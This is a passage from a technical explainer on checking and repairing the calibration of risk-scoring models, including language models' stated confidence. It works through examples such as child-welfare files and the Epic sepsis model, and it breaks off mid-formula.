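Few studies have tested what people do with these scores. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. The raters then saw an AI grader's score and reasons for each rating and could revise their own. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the original. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. They reported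 less agreement with a false score than with a sound one about 77% of the time.

These raters were clearly not copying blindly, although errors of two points on a five-point scale should be easier to notice than the ten-point overconfidence that most people missed in the photograph experiment. The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret because no group rated the videos twice without the AI, so a second look may account for some of it. The researcher who decided the correct scores had also read the AI's comments first, so raters who moved towards the AI may have come closer to those scores partly because the comments had influenced them. The AI's own error, measured against the average of the experts' unaided ratings, was 0.85, about the same as a typical expert's.

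## How to measure and repair calibration

An office can check both an AI grader and a child-welfare model by comparing their past scores with what turned out to be true. The arithmetic is easy, but the result can mislead because chance alone produces gaps between scores and outcomes, errors in different groups can cancel out, and some outcomes may be missing or wrong.

### Two hundred files

Suppose a model gives each of 200 files one of four scores, and the office later learns which children were in danger.

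| Score | Files | Expected in danger | Actually in danger | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 7 | 10 | 14% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 20 | 33% |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 20 | 50% |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 18 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 96 | 68 | 34% |

The quickest check is to compare the mean score with the base rate, the share of all files that turn out badly. Here the mean score is 48% and the base rate is 34%, so the scores are 14 points too high on average.

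A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the score to show which scores are miscalibrated. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In this example, the point for 10% lies slightly above the diagonal and the other three lie well below it. A line through the points is flatter than the diagonal, which means the scores are too extreme.

Real models seldom give two files the same score, so the office has to group similar scores into bins, and the diagram can change with the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) uses the data to set the bins. Its method sorts the files by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with higher scores has the lower observed rate, until the rates never fall as scores rise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds bands around the diagonal that show how far a calibrated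 model's points could stray by chance.

The calibration intercept and slope summarise the diagram in two numbers. To find them, a statistician fits the line

log odds of danger = α + β × log odds of the score.

A calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. For the 200 files, α is −0.69 and β is 0.5, so the true odds are half the square root of the stated odds. For example, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The square root of 9 is 3, and half of that is 1.5, so the true odds are 1.5 to 1. This is a probability of 60%, which matches the observed rate. Real data never fit this neatly. Scores are too extreme when the slope is below 1 and too close to the base rate when it is above 1. They are usually too high when the intercept is negative. Many statisticians hold the slope at 1 when estimating the intercept, so that it reflects only the average error. This gives an intercept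 of −0.92 for these files.

Van Calster and colleagues report an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 for the coronary model that did badly in Innsbruck. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports a better slope for a model called ADNEX, 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05). Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model with a perfect intercept and slope can still be miscalibrated, because its true calibration curve may bend away from the diagonal and back.

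Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean score in bin b − observed rate in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in the bin and n is the total. For the 200 files, the expected and actual numbers of children in danger differ by 3, 10, 12 and 9. These add up to 34, and 34/200 is an ECE of 17 points. It is larger than the average error of 14 points because the scores of 10% are too low, and the ECE does not let that offset the others.

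The Brier score is the mean squared gap between score and outcome, which the ten-file example split into resolution and miscalibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* derives the version for bins. Within a bin, the mean squared gap is the squared difference between the score and the observed rate, plus the spread of the outcomes around that rate. In the 80% group this is 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.34. Averaging over all the bins gives

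Brier score = Σ w_b(s_b − q_b)² − Σ w_b(q_b − q)² + q(1 − q),

where w_b is the bin's share of the files, s_b its score, q_b its observed rate and q the base rate. For the 200 files, miscalibration is 0.040, resolution is 0.029 and the last term is 0.224, so the Brier score is 0.236.

According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should have more resolution than miscalibration. This model has less, so the office would have had a better Brier score (0.224) by giving every file 34%. But removing the miscalibration would improve the model's score to 0.196, so the office should repair the model before considering whether to discard it.

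The split between calibration and resolution depends on the bins. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the split is exact only for the binned scores. If every file has its own score and its own bin, each observed rate is 0% or 100%, and any model appears to have perfect resolution and terrible calibration.

### Errors that come from chance

Even a perfectly calibrated model will show an ECE above zero. If the true rate is 80%, the observed rate differs from it by an average of about 6 points in bins of 25 cases, 3 points in bins of 100 and 1 point in bins of 1,000. The ECE averages the absolute sizes of these gaps, so they do not cancel out across bins. An office that compares raw ECEs between groups will therefore tend to conclude that its model is worst calibrated for the smallest groups, even if it is equally well calibrated for all of them. *Verified Uncertainty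 Calibration* (2019) adds that the excess can differ between models, so raw ECEs may also rank models wrongly.

Confidence intervals are the simplest remedy. In the 80% group, 20 of 40 children were in danger, which gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 65% for the true rate. This interval excludes 80%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interval for the slope runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, so two hundred files are enough to show that these scores are too extreme, but not to estimate precisely by how much.

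Another remedy subtracts the error that chance would produce. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, start with each bin's squared gap and deduct

(1 / n_b²) × Σ (outcome − score)².

For a calibrated bin of 100 cases at 80%, the squared gap and the deduction both average 0.0016, so the difference averages zero. For the 200 files, the deduction lowers the total only from 0.040 to 0.035, so most of the measured miscalibration is real.

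T-Cal then uses this estimate in a formal test. It divides the scores into 2 bins, then 4, then 8 and so on, and reports miscalibration if the estimate is too large at any of these scales. Each scale uses a stricter significance level to allow for the repeated tests. In simulations, T-Cal detected errors that alternated between too high and too low within a few points, while tests with a fixed number of bins missed them regardless of the amount of data. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can detect every such pattern from a finite sample unless the error changes reasonably smoothly with the score.

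Tests of three image classifiers also show that a raw expected calibration error (ECE) can be uninformative on its own. After recalibration, one classifier had an ECE of 0.62% and failed the test for calibration, while another had an ECE of 1.13% and passed. Passing means only that the test found no significant evidence of miscalibration.

In medicine, many researchers use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed cases in groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because it often misses real errors, and its p-value indicates neither their size nor their direction. A test of the intercept and slope is more informative because the two estimates show how the predictions are miscalibrated. For the 200 files, this test rejects calibration with a p-value below one in a billion.

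With enough data, any formal test will reject a model for an error too small to matter, so an office should decide beforehand how much error it can accept. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), for example, counts a model as calibrated on average if the mean score is within 1 percentage point of the true rate, and as weakly calibrated if the intercept and slope are also within 0.1 of their ideal values. These limits suit a simulation in which the researchers know every true risk. An office may be able to accept more error, depending on its cut-off and its reviewers.

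### How many cases a check needs

To test a stated probability s when the true rate is q, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an office needs about

n = [(1.96√(s(1 − s)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) / (s − q)]²

labelled cases. If the score is 80% and the true rate is 70%, that is 137 cases. If the true rate is 75%, it is 528, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

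The office needs that many cases with a score near 80% in every group it tests. Suppose a tenth of calls are about families new to the county, and a tenth of those families score near 80%. To collect 137 of them, the office needs 13,700 calls with known outcomes. To collect 528, it needs 52,800, more than four times the number De-Arteaga and colleagues had for their Allegheny study.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a calibrated model is tested on ten groups at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one group will look miscalibrated. Dividing the significance level by ten solves this, but raises the two sample sizes to 228 and 885.

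Estimating a whole calibration curve takes more cases than testing one score. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without, and say it is reasonable to estimate only the intercept and slope in smaller samples. Even the slope can be imprecise. In simulations from *External validation of clinical prediction models*, its 95% confidence interval was more than 0.5 wide on average when about 50 patients had the outcome. Narrowing it to 0.2 took at least 400 such patients, even when the outcome was rare and the risks varied widely. When nearly everyone had a similar risk, the interval was still more than 1 wide with about 500 such patients. A fixed minimum, such as 200 patients with the outcome, may therefore be far too low for a model with little resolution.

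### Errors that matter to a decision

The ECE can also change sharply when scores barely move, and more data does not fix this. Suppose a model gives 100 files a score of 50%, and half of the children are in danger, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If an update moves the 50 children in danger to 49.9% and the 50 safe ones to 50.1%, the ECE jumps from 0 to about 50 points, although each score has changed by only 0.1 points.

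*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes measuring how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In this example the distance is at most 0.1 points. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that no fast general method can compute the distance exactly unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, but good approximations exist. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) gives a test based on this idea that remains fast on large data sets.

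A small distance suggests that the scores are sound, but an office also wants to know how much miscalibration will harm its decisions. Suppose two agencies use the model from the 200-file example. The first has a cut-off of 20% and visits every family with a score of 50% or more. The observed rates in those groups are all above 20%, and the rate in the group it doesn't visit is 14%, so an ECE of 17 points does not lead this agency to any wrong decisions about which groups to visit. The second agency has a cut-off of 40%. It also visits the families with a score of 50%, but only a third of those children are in danger, which is below its cut-off, so it should not visit that group.

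*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) defines the calibration decision loss as the most anyone could lose by trusting the scores, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is at most twice the ECE, so no user can lose much when the ECE is small. A large ECE may still be harmless to an office that uses a single cut-off. Such an office should concentrate its labelled cases on scores near that cut-off.

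*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can estimate the full decision loss from a finite sample. If every case has a different score, someone who knows the outcomes can match each score to the outcome that followed, so trusting the scores will look like a mistake even if they are perfectly calibrated. In the paper's example, the apparent loss is at least 1/9, however many cases there are.

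They avoid the problem by having reviewers round each score before acting on it. Many cases then share the same rounded score, and an office can check those cases together. One version uses about as many levels as the cube root of the number of cases, or ten levels for 1,000 cases. The estimation error shrinks as that cube root grows, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a new measure that needs less data. An office has little reason to display more precision than it has checked, such as showing a screener 73.4% when it has tested only whether scores in the seventies are about right.

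### Groups with opposite errors

Correcting the scores overall can still leave opposite errors in two groups, like those for the city and country families described earlier. Suppose the office replaces each score in the 200 files with its observed rate, so the 40 files that scored 80% now score 50%. If 20 of those files cover city families with a true rate of 30%, and 20 cover country families with a true rate of 70%, no adjustment based on the score alone can correct both errors.

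The office can calibrate each group separately, but this becomes harder when groups overlap. A family may live in a rural area, be new to the county and have a baby, and correcting the scores for families with babies may make the scores for rural families less well calibrated.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to deal with this. The original method starts from a list of groups and searches for a combination of group and score where the gap is too large. It moves those scores to the observed rate, then searches again. The search must end, because the mean squared error cannot fall below zero and each correction lowers it by the square of the gap times the share of files corrected. For example, moving the 20 city files from 50% to 30% lowers the error by 0.2² × 0.1 = 0.004.

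The paper proves that this is possible for any list of sufficiently large groups, but it can require a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a result that the number of cases needed grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as many cases. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a longer list requires little extra data if the groups are large. The paper also shows that measuring how far a given model is from multicalibration can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated model.

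Special methods for multicalibration do not always beat ordinary calibration methods. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark tests in which ordinary methods produced better results across groups than holding back part of the data for a separate multicalibration step. In *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), a model used US census data to predict whether a household had a laptop. Isotonic regression, an ordinary method, reduced one measure of error across groups from 0.047 to 0.032, but Platt scaling, another ordinary method, raised it to 0.406. An increase this large may come from how the researchers applied the method, but it is a good reason to test a repair before using it.

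Multicalibration covers only the groups on the list. If the list omits families without a local record, the model can pass every check and still be badly wrong about them.

### Missing and mistaken outcomes

All these methods require the office to know what happened in each case. In child welfare, it learns this mostly for the families it chose to investigate, a gap researchers call the selective labels problem. Of the 60 files that scored 50%, 20 involved a child in danger. Suppose screeners investigated the 30 with the most alarming calls and found a child in danger in 15 of them. The observed rate is 50%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated, but only 5 of the other 30 files involved a child in danger, which makes the true rate 33%. Without assumptions about the other 30 outcomes, the office can conclude only that the true rate is between 25% and 75%.

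*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such outcomes also predicts the risk among people whom a human decision-maker already thought risky, which is not the risk the office wants to know. Hospitals have a version of this problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when only some patients receive the definitive examination.

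Researchers have several ways to fill in the missing outcomes, and each relies on a different assumption. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) predicts them from similar cases with known outcomes. This works if investigated and uninvestigated families with the same records have the same risk, but that assumption fails when screeners respond to something the records leave out, such as fear in a caller's voice. The 2018 paper suggests treating cases as negative when experts consistently agree that they are, but this would build any mistake the experts share into the model. Angelova and colleagues used the outcomes of people released by lenient judges, which requires cases to be assigned to judges almost at random.

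A safer check uses an outcome that does not depend on the decision to investigate. The Colorado trial used hospital records for all the children, although injuries that reach a hospital are only part of the harm an agency wants to prevent. An agency could also investigate a small random sample of the files it would normally close. This would give an unbiased result, but some families would get a visit that nobody thought necessary.

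Once a model is in use, its scores can change the outcomes. Suppose 100 children have a true risk of 80% without help and the model scores them correctly. The agency visits them all and prevents half the harm, so 40 come to harm. In a routine check, the model then appears to overestimate risk by 40 points. If the developers "correct" the score to 40% and the agency's cut-off is 50%, nobody will visit the next 100 such children, and 80 will come to harm. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that change both the outcomes and which outcomes anyone sees, and shows that retraining only on the visible cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one. The score can also influence the label directly, if a social worker who has seen an 80% score is more likely to record danger. An agency can avoid both effects by hiding the scores from reviewers while it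 collects outcomes.

Sometimes the only available labels are experts' opinions, which can be wrong. If an expert mislabels a random 10% of cases, a true rate of 80% will appear as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and a true rate of 20% will appear as 26%. A perfectly calibrated model will then look too extreme. An office that collected 528 cases to find a 5-point error could mistake this 6-point gap for a fault in the model and adjust a model that needed no repair.

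If the office knows the experts' error rate e, it can recover the true rate from the apparent one:

true rate = (apparent rate − e) / (1 − 2e).

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) extends this kind of correction to groups and several kinds of imperfect labels. The formula fails if experts err more often in one direction or on one kind of case. A majority vote of three experts reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8% if they err independently, but it doesn't correct mistakes they all make.

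Reporting certain outcomes separately from guessed ones helps readers see how much of a result depends on opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from seeing whether a patient would have recovered. It uses ordinary measures for patients with a known outcome and experts' guesses for the rest.

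### Repairing the scores

Recalibration converts each score into a new one. Van Calster and colleagues suggest that repairing a medical model may start with the intercept, which raises or lowers all log odds by the same amount. Platt scaling uses both the intercept and the slope from the calibration line. Temperature scaling, popular for neural networks, divides the log odds by a single number, so it changes how extreme the scores are without shifting them all in the same direction. Isotonic regression replaces scores with observed rates and uses the merging method of Dimitriadis and colleagues to keep the rates from falling as scores rise.

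The table applies each method to the 200 files.

| Original score | Observed rate | Intercept only | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling or isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 4% | 26% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 61% | 66% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 78% | 74% | 60% |
| ECE (17 points before repair) | | 10 points | 14 points | 0 |

Changing only the intercept corrects the average but moves the lowest score further from the truth. Temperature scaling makes the scores less extreme, but a score of 50% doesn't change, and the mean score is still 48%. Platt scaling corrects both the average and the extreme scores because the true curve happens to have the shape that Platt scaling fits.

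Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. If only 12 of the 40 files scored 80% had involved danger, the observed rate would have fallen from 33% at a score of 50% to 30% at a score of 80%. Isotonic regression would have merged the two groups and scored all 100 files at 32%. This is sensible if the drop is due to chance, but it discards a small difference if the drop is real.

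Isotonic regression is flexible, so it can easily overfit a small sample. If the five files with the highest scores all happen to involve danger, it will give all five a new score of 100%. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it is usually the safer choice when there are few labelled cases. Isotonic regression becomes more attractive as the number of cases grows.

Relabelling cannot add resolution, as with model A in the ten-file example. These methods also cannot correct the order of wrongly ranked files.

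The zero in the last column is too optimistic, because it comes from the same files that determined the repair. The observed rate of 50% comes from only 40 files and has a standard error of 8 points. If the office used these observed rates as scores for new families, they would typically be about 5 points off. The office therefore needs one set of cases to fit the repair and another to test it. Neither set should include the model's training cases, because an overfitted model looks better calibrated on those than it is. Both sets should come from the place where reviewers will use the scores. Researchers in Innsbruck improved the coronary model by re-estimating all of it on local patients. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this only when the local sample is fairly large.

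Recalibration often falls short when tested on separate data. Lee and colleagues applied five recalibration methods to their three image classifiers, and only two of the 15 recalibrated versions passed a formal test of calibration. Most had a lower ECE than before, but Platt scaling raised the ECE of one classifier from 2.02% to 2.32%.

### Language models' stated confidence

A user can ask a language model how sure it is of an answer, and many developers treat the reply as a probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

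The size and direction of the error depended on how hard the questions were. The models were overconfident about logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and about spotting false answers, but mostly underconfident about school science and reading comprehension. Because these question sets also differ in subject, another test varied only the difficulty. In it, the model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and estimates the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability, so no labels are missing or wrong. The models' average estimate was 34.2% for a guess within one year, compared with a true figure of 9.6%, and 80.5% for a guess within 20 years, compared with a true figure of 92.0%.

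People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues explain it by saying that confidence changes less than accuracy when questions get harder or easier. Applying one correction to every question is therefore risky. Lowering confidence by nine points would fix the average over all the questions but make the model even more underconfident on the easy ones. An office should fit the correction using the kind of questions its reviewers ask.

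Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the life-expectancy test, their average ECE was 3.7 points, against 15.0 for the others, and their confidence followed the true probability much more closely (correlation of 0.94 against 0.48). Reasoning may not fully explain the difference, since the other group included some smaller and older models. The reasoning models also gave 91% of their answers as multiples of 5%, so even well-calibrated stated confidence is fairly coarse.

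ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four answers and always stating 25%.

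The researchers treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is worse than the random guesser's. Scoring worse than the random guesser therefore doesn't prove miscalibration. The worst result, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, does prove it, because a model that always stated its own accuracy could never score above 0.25.

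By the same arithmetic, one volunteer's stated confidence was a much better guide to which answers to doubt than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and this guidance is what a reviewer most needs from a model's confidence. The volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and scored 0.103. Always stating 70.5% confidence would have given the volunteer a score of 0.208, and always stating 82.7% would have given Gemini 0.143. Varying their confidence from question to question improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040. However, this is a single person on 200 questions, and developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

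Some models' stated confidence hardly varies, so recalibration cannot repair it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Recalibration could lower that confidence to the model's average accuracy, but it would still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

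A model's internal activity may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads this estimate and steers the model's stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This requires access to the model's internals. An office that buys its model as an online service can instead ask the same question many times and use the share of matching answers to estimate confidence, as Jain and colleagues did in their fact-checking study.

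On ConfidenceBench, larger models had lower (better) Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, did worse than both models from the previous generation. An office that fits a correction to one version of a language model will need new labelled cases to refit it when the supplier replaces the model.

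## What to check before a scoring model advises reviewers

After an office has repaired its model's scores, it still has to decide whether to show them to reviewers. It makes sense to run the quick checks first, so that the office can find a fault such as a broken database query before starting a two-year trial.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Result that should stop the release |
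|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing live inputs with recalculated ones | Missing or miscalculated inputs | Mistakes in the records themselves | An unexplained mismatch that moves scores across the cut-off |
| Validation on local, recent cases | Poor ranking, biased scores, a cut-off that does not suit the site | Faults that appear only in live use | Bias that may exceed the tolerance, overall or in one group |
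| Silent running | Live faults and recent changes in the cases | Reviewers' reactions to the scores | Bias as above, or live scores that differ from the validation scores for no known reason |
| Comparison trial | The effect of the scores on decisions | Slow changes, such as a loss of skill | Advice that may be worse than no advice by more than the office can accept |

### A tolerance for bias

The office should decide how much bias it can accept before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick a limit that the model meets. In the Wisconsin bail trial, Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations were probably too severe unless a county gave heavy weight to preventing new crimes and missed court dates. A county that had not chosen that weight beforehand could have used the same results to justify either keeping the tool or dropping it.

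The limit follows from how much harm each kind of mistake does. The agency that regards a missed child as four times as bad as a needless visit therefore sets its cut-off at a score of 20%. If a family's true risk is q, the expected harm, measured in needless visits, is 1 − q from visiting and 4q from staying away. Visiting a family whose true risk is below 20% thus does 1 − 5q more expected harm than staying away, which is 0.25 at a true risk of 15%.

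Now suppose that every score is 10 points too high, and that each percentage point near the cut-off contains 2% of the files. In every 1,000 calls, the agency visits 200 families whose true risk is between 10% and 20%. The average loss is 0.25, so the bias costs as much as 50 needless visits. A bias of 5 points affects only 100 families, with an average loss of 0.125, and costs as much as 12.5 visits. In general,

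loss per file = ½ × f × b² × (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss),

where b is the bias as a fraction and f is the density of scores near the cut-off (2 in this example). Halving the bias cuts the harm to a quarter. An agency that could accept a loss of 12 or 13 visits per 1,000 calls would set its tolerance at 5 points.

This calculation assumes the score alone determines the decision. Reviewers may correct some of the bias, but the office should not rely on this until it has measured how much they correct.

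### Live inputs

A model can pass every test on stored data and then fail because it receives different data once in use. This happened in Allegheny County, and De-Arteaga and colleagues located the fault by recalculating each input from the records and counting how often it differed from the value the model had received. For the six yes-or-no inputs with the most mismatches, they also compared how often the model received a zero with how often it should have.

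Before any reviewer sees a score, an office can check the model's inputs if it stores every one at the moment of scoring. It should recalculate them the same night, before legitimate updates change the records. It should use a separately written query, because rerunning a faulty one would produce the same wrong value, such as an incorrect zero.

The office should also count the files that get no score. In Allegheny County, 7.5% of calls had too little information for a score, and screeners had to judge those calls without one.

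### Local cases and the Epic sepsis model

The history of one sepsis model shows how much a local test can reveal. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

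*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found that its scores were poorly calibrated. The model also had only a 0.63 chance of giving a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that Epic's own documents had put that chance between 0.76 and 0.83.

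Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 181 stays, of which 22 involved sepsis, so it missed the other 44 cases. Doctors had given antibiotics in time in all but about 5 of those 22 stays, and the patients treated late were the ones an alert was most likely to help.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. He did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. An office should therefore find out exactly which outcome a supplier's accuracy figures refer to. It also cannot safely rely on another site's results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model in which the same measure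 ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and that each hospital trains it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version ranked patients better than the old one at all four, but its performance varied widely.

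| Health system | Ranking (0.5 is chance) | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Share of patients above it who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Even after local training, no single cut-off suited all four sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases studied there. The researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so a cut-off of 14 would catch 60% of the cases studied but only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

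Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, the better version, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

A local test should require evidence that the model's bias is small. Finding no significant bias in 100 files is weak evidence of this, so the office should require the whole confidence interval for the bias to lie within its tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points and a cut-off of 20%, the office needs about 1,000 labelled files near the cut-off for an unbiased model to pass 95% of the time, roughly twice as many as it would need to detect a 5-point bias. Some groups will have too few files for the model to pass. The model may be accurate for these groups, but the office can withhold their scores from reviewers until it has evidence of this.

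### Silent running

After validating the model on old cases, the office can test it on new ones through silent running. The model scores each case as it arrives, but reviewers and their supervisors do not see the scores. Once the outcomes are known, the office repeats the calibration checks. Because nobody has acted on the scores, they cannot have changed the outcomes or how staff recorded them.

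How long it takes to check calibration on live cases depends on the outcome the model predicts. A hospital learns within days whether a patient has sepsis. A child-welfare office whose model predicts removal from home within two years, like the one in Colorado, has to wait two years for the first complete results. In the meantime, it can compare the spread of live scores with their spread in validation and check the scores against early outcomes, such as a second call within six months. Early outcomes can reveal a serious fault, but a model that predicts them well may still predict removals badly.

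The wait also gives the office a baseline of the ordinary decisions screeners make without the model. The office cannot collect that baseline again once screeners have seen the scores.

In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues write that silent testing of both versions of the sepsis model would have been ideal, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. Version 2 therefore triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently. This may have favoured version 2, because the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm could be counted as sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

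Silent running leaves the problem of selective labels in place, so the office still needs one of the remedies for missing outcomes.

Staff who run the test may also find it hard to say nothing when the model gives 95% to a file that a screener is about to close, even though nobody knows yet whether 95% means danger. The office can agree in advance to show a supervisor any score above a certain level, but it then loses its cleanest evidence on whether the highest scores are accurate.

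### What a calibration test cannot show

All these checks compare scores with outcomes. Reviewers' decisions do not enter the calculation, so the same result is compatible with very different decisions.

Two hypothetical offices use the same calibrated model on identical sets of 100 files. The model is right on 80 files and unaided screeners are right on 75. Both are right on 62, only the model on 18, and only the screeners on 13. In the first office, screeners switch to the model's answer on 9 of the 18 files where it would correct them and 3 of the 13 where it would mislead them, so they get 81 right. In the second office, they switch on 3 of the 18 and 8 of the 13, and get 70 right. A calibration report would be the same for both offices, even though the model's advice improves accuracy only in the first and reduces it in the second.

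### The comparison trial

To test how its own reviewers respond to the score, the office can randomly assign incoming files to one of three arms: a reviewer without the score, a reviewer with the score, or separate judgement under a fixed rule such as the confirmation tree. If it scores every file, it can also work out what the model alone would have decided. The Wisconsin trial ran two arms with little more than a clerk and the last digit of the case number.

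Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that a fair comparison of this kind requires random assignment and a score that affects the outcome only through the decision. The second condition might fail if a judge told defendants that an algorithm had rated them dangerous, because hearing this could change how they behaved. When both conditions hold, researchers can use the trial's data to evaluate even algorithms that weren't used in it. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated a large language model this way and found that it would have made worse bail decisions than the judge.

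A trial's average result can hide opposite effects in different groups. The Wisconsin printout made little difference overall, but Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. An office should therefore choose which groups to compare before its trial starts, and make sure it has enough files from each.

Separate judgement needs its own arm. It begins with the same unaided reading as the reviewer-alone arm, but only a live test can show how tiebreakers judge when they know there is a disagreement.

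Randomising files means the same screener works both with and without scores, and may repeat the model's errors on files that have none, as the medical students did after their labels disappeared. The difference between the arms would then look smaller than it should. Comparing decisions on files without scores with the baseline from silent running can help detect this, because the two should be about the same.

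Live files may include few of the errors that the office most fears, and the office could not ethically add false scores to them. It can use false scores on closed files with known outcomes, if reviewers agree beforehand to see some without knowing which scores are false. It might raise every score by ten points for some reviewers, and for others give low scores to all families without a local record. Reviewers who expect false scores will be more alert than usual, so this test probably overestimates how many errors they would catch in ordinary work. If they still miss most of the errors, the office should not rely on them as a safeguard.

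To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, each arm needs about 1,250 independent decisions. Allowing for three comparisons between the arms raises this to about 1,670. Decisions by the same person are not independent, because a weak reviewer is weak on many files. If the office assigns whole reviewers to arms, it has to multiply the number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

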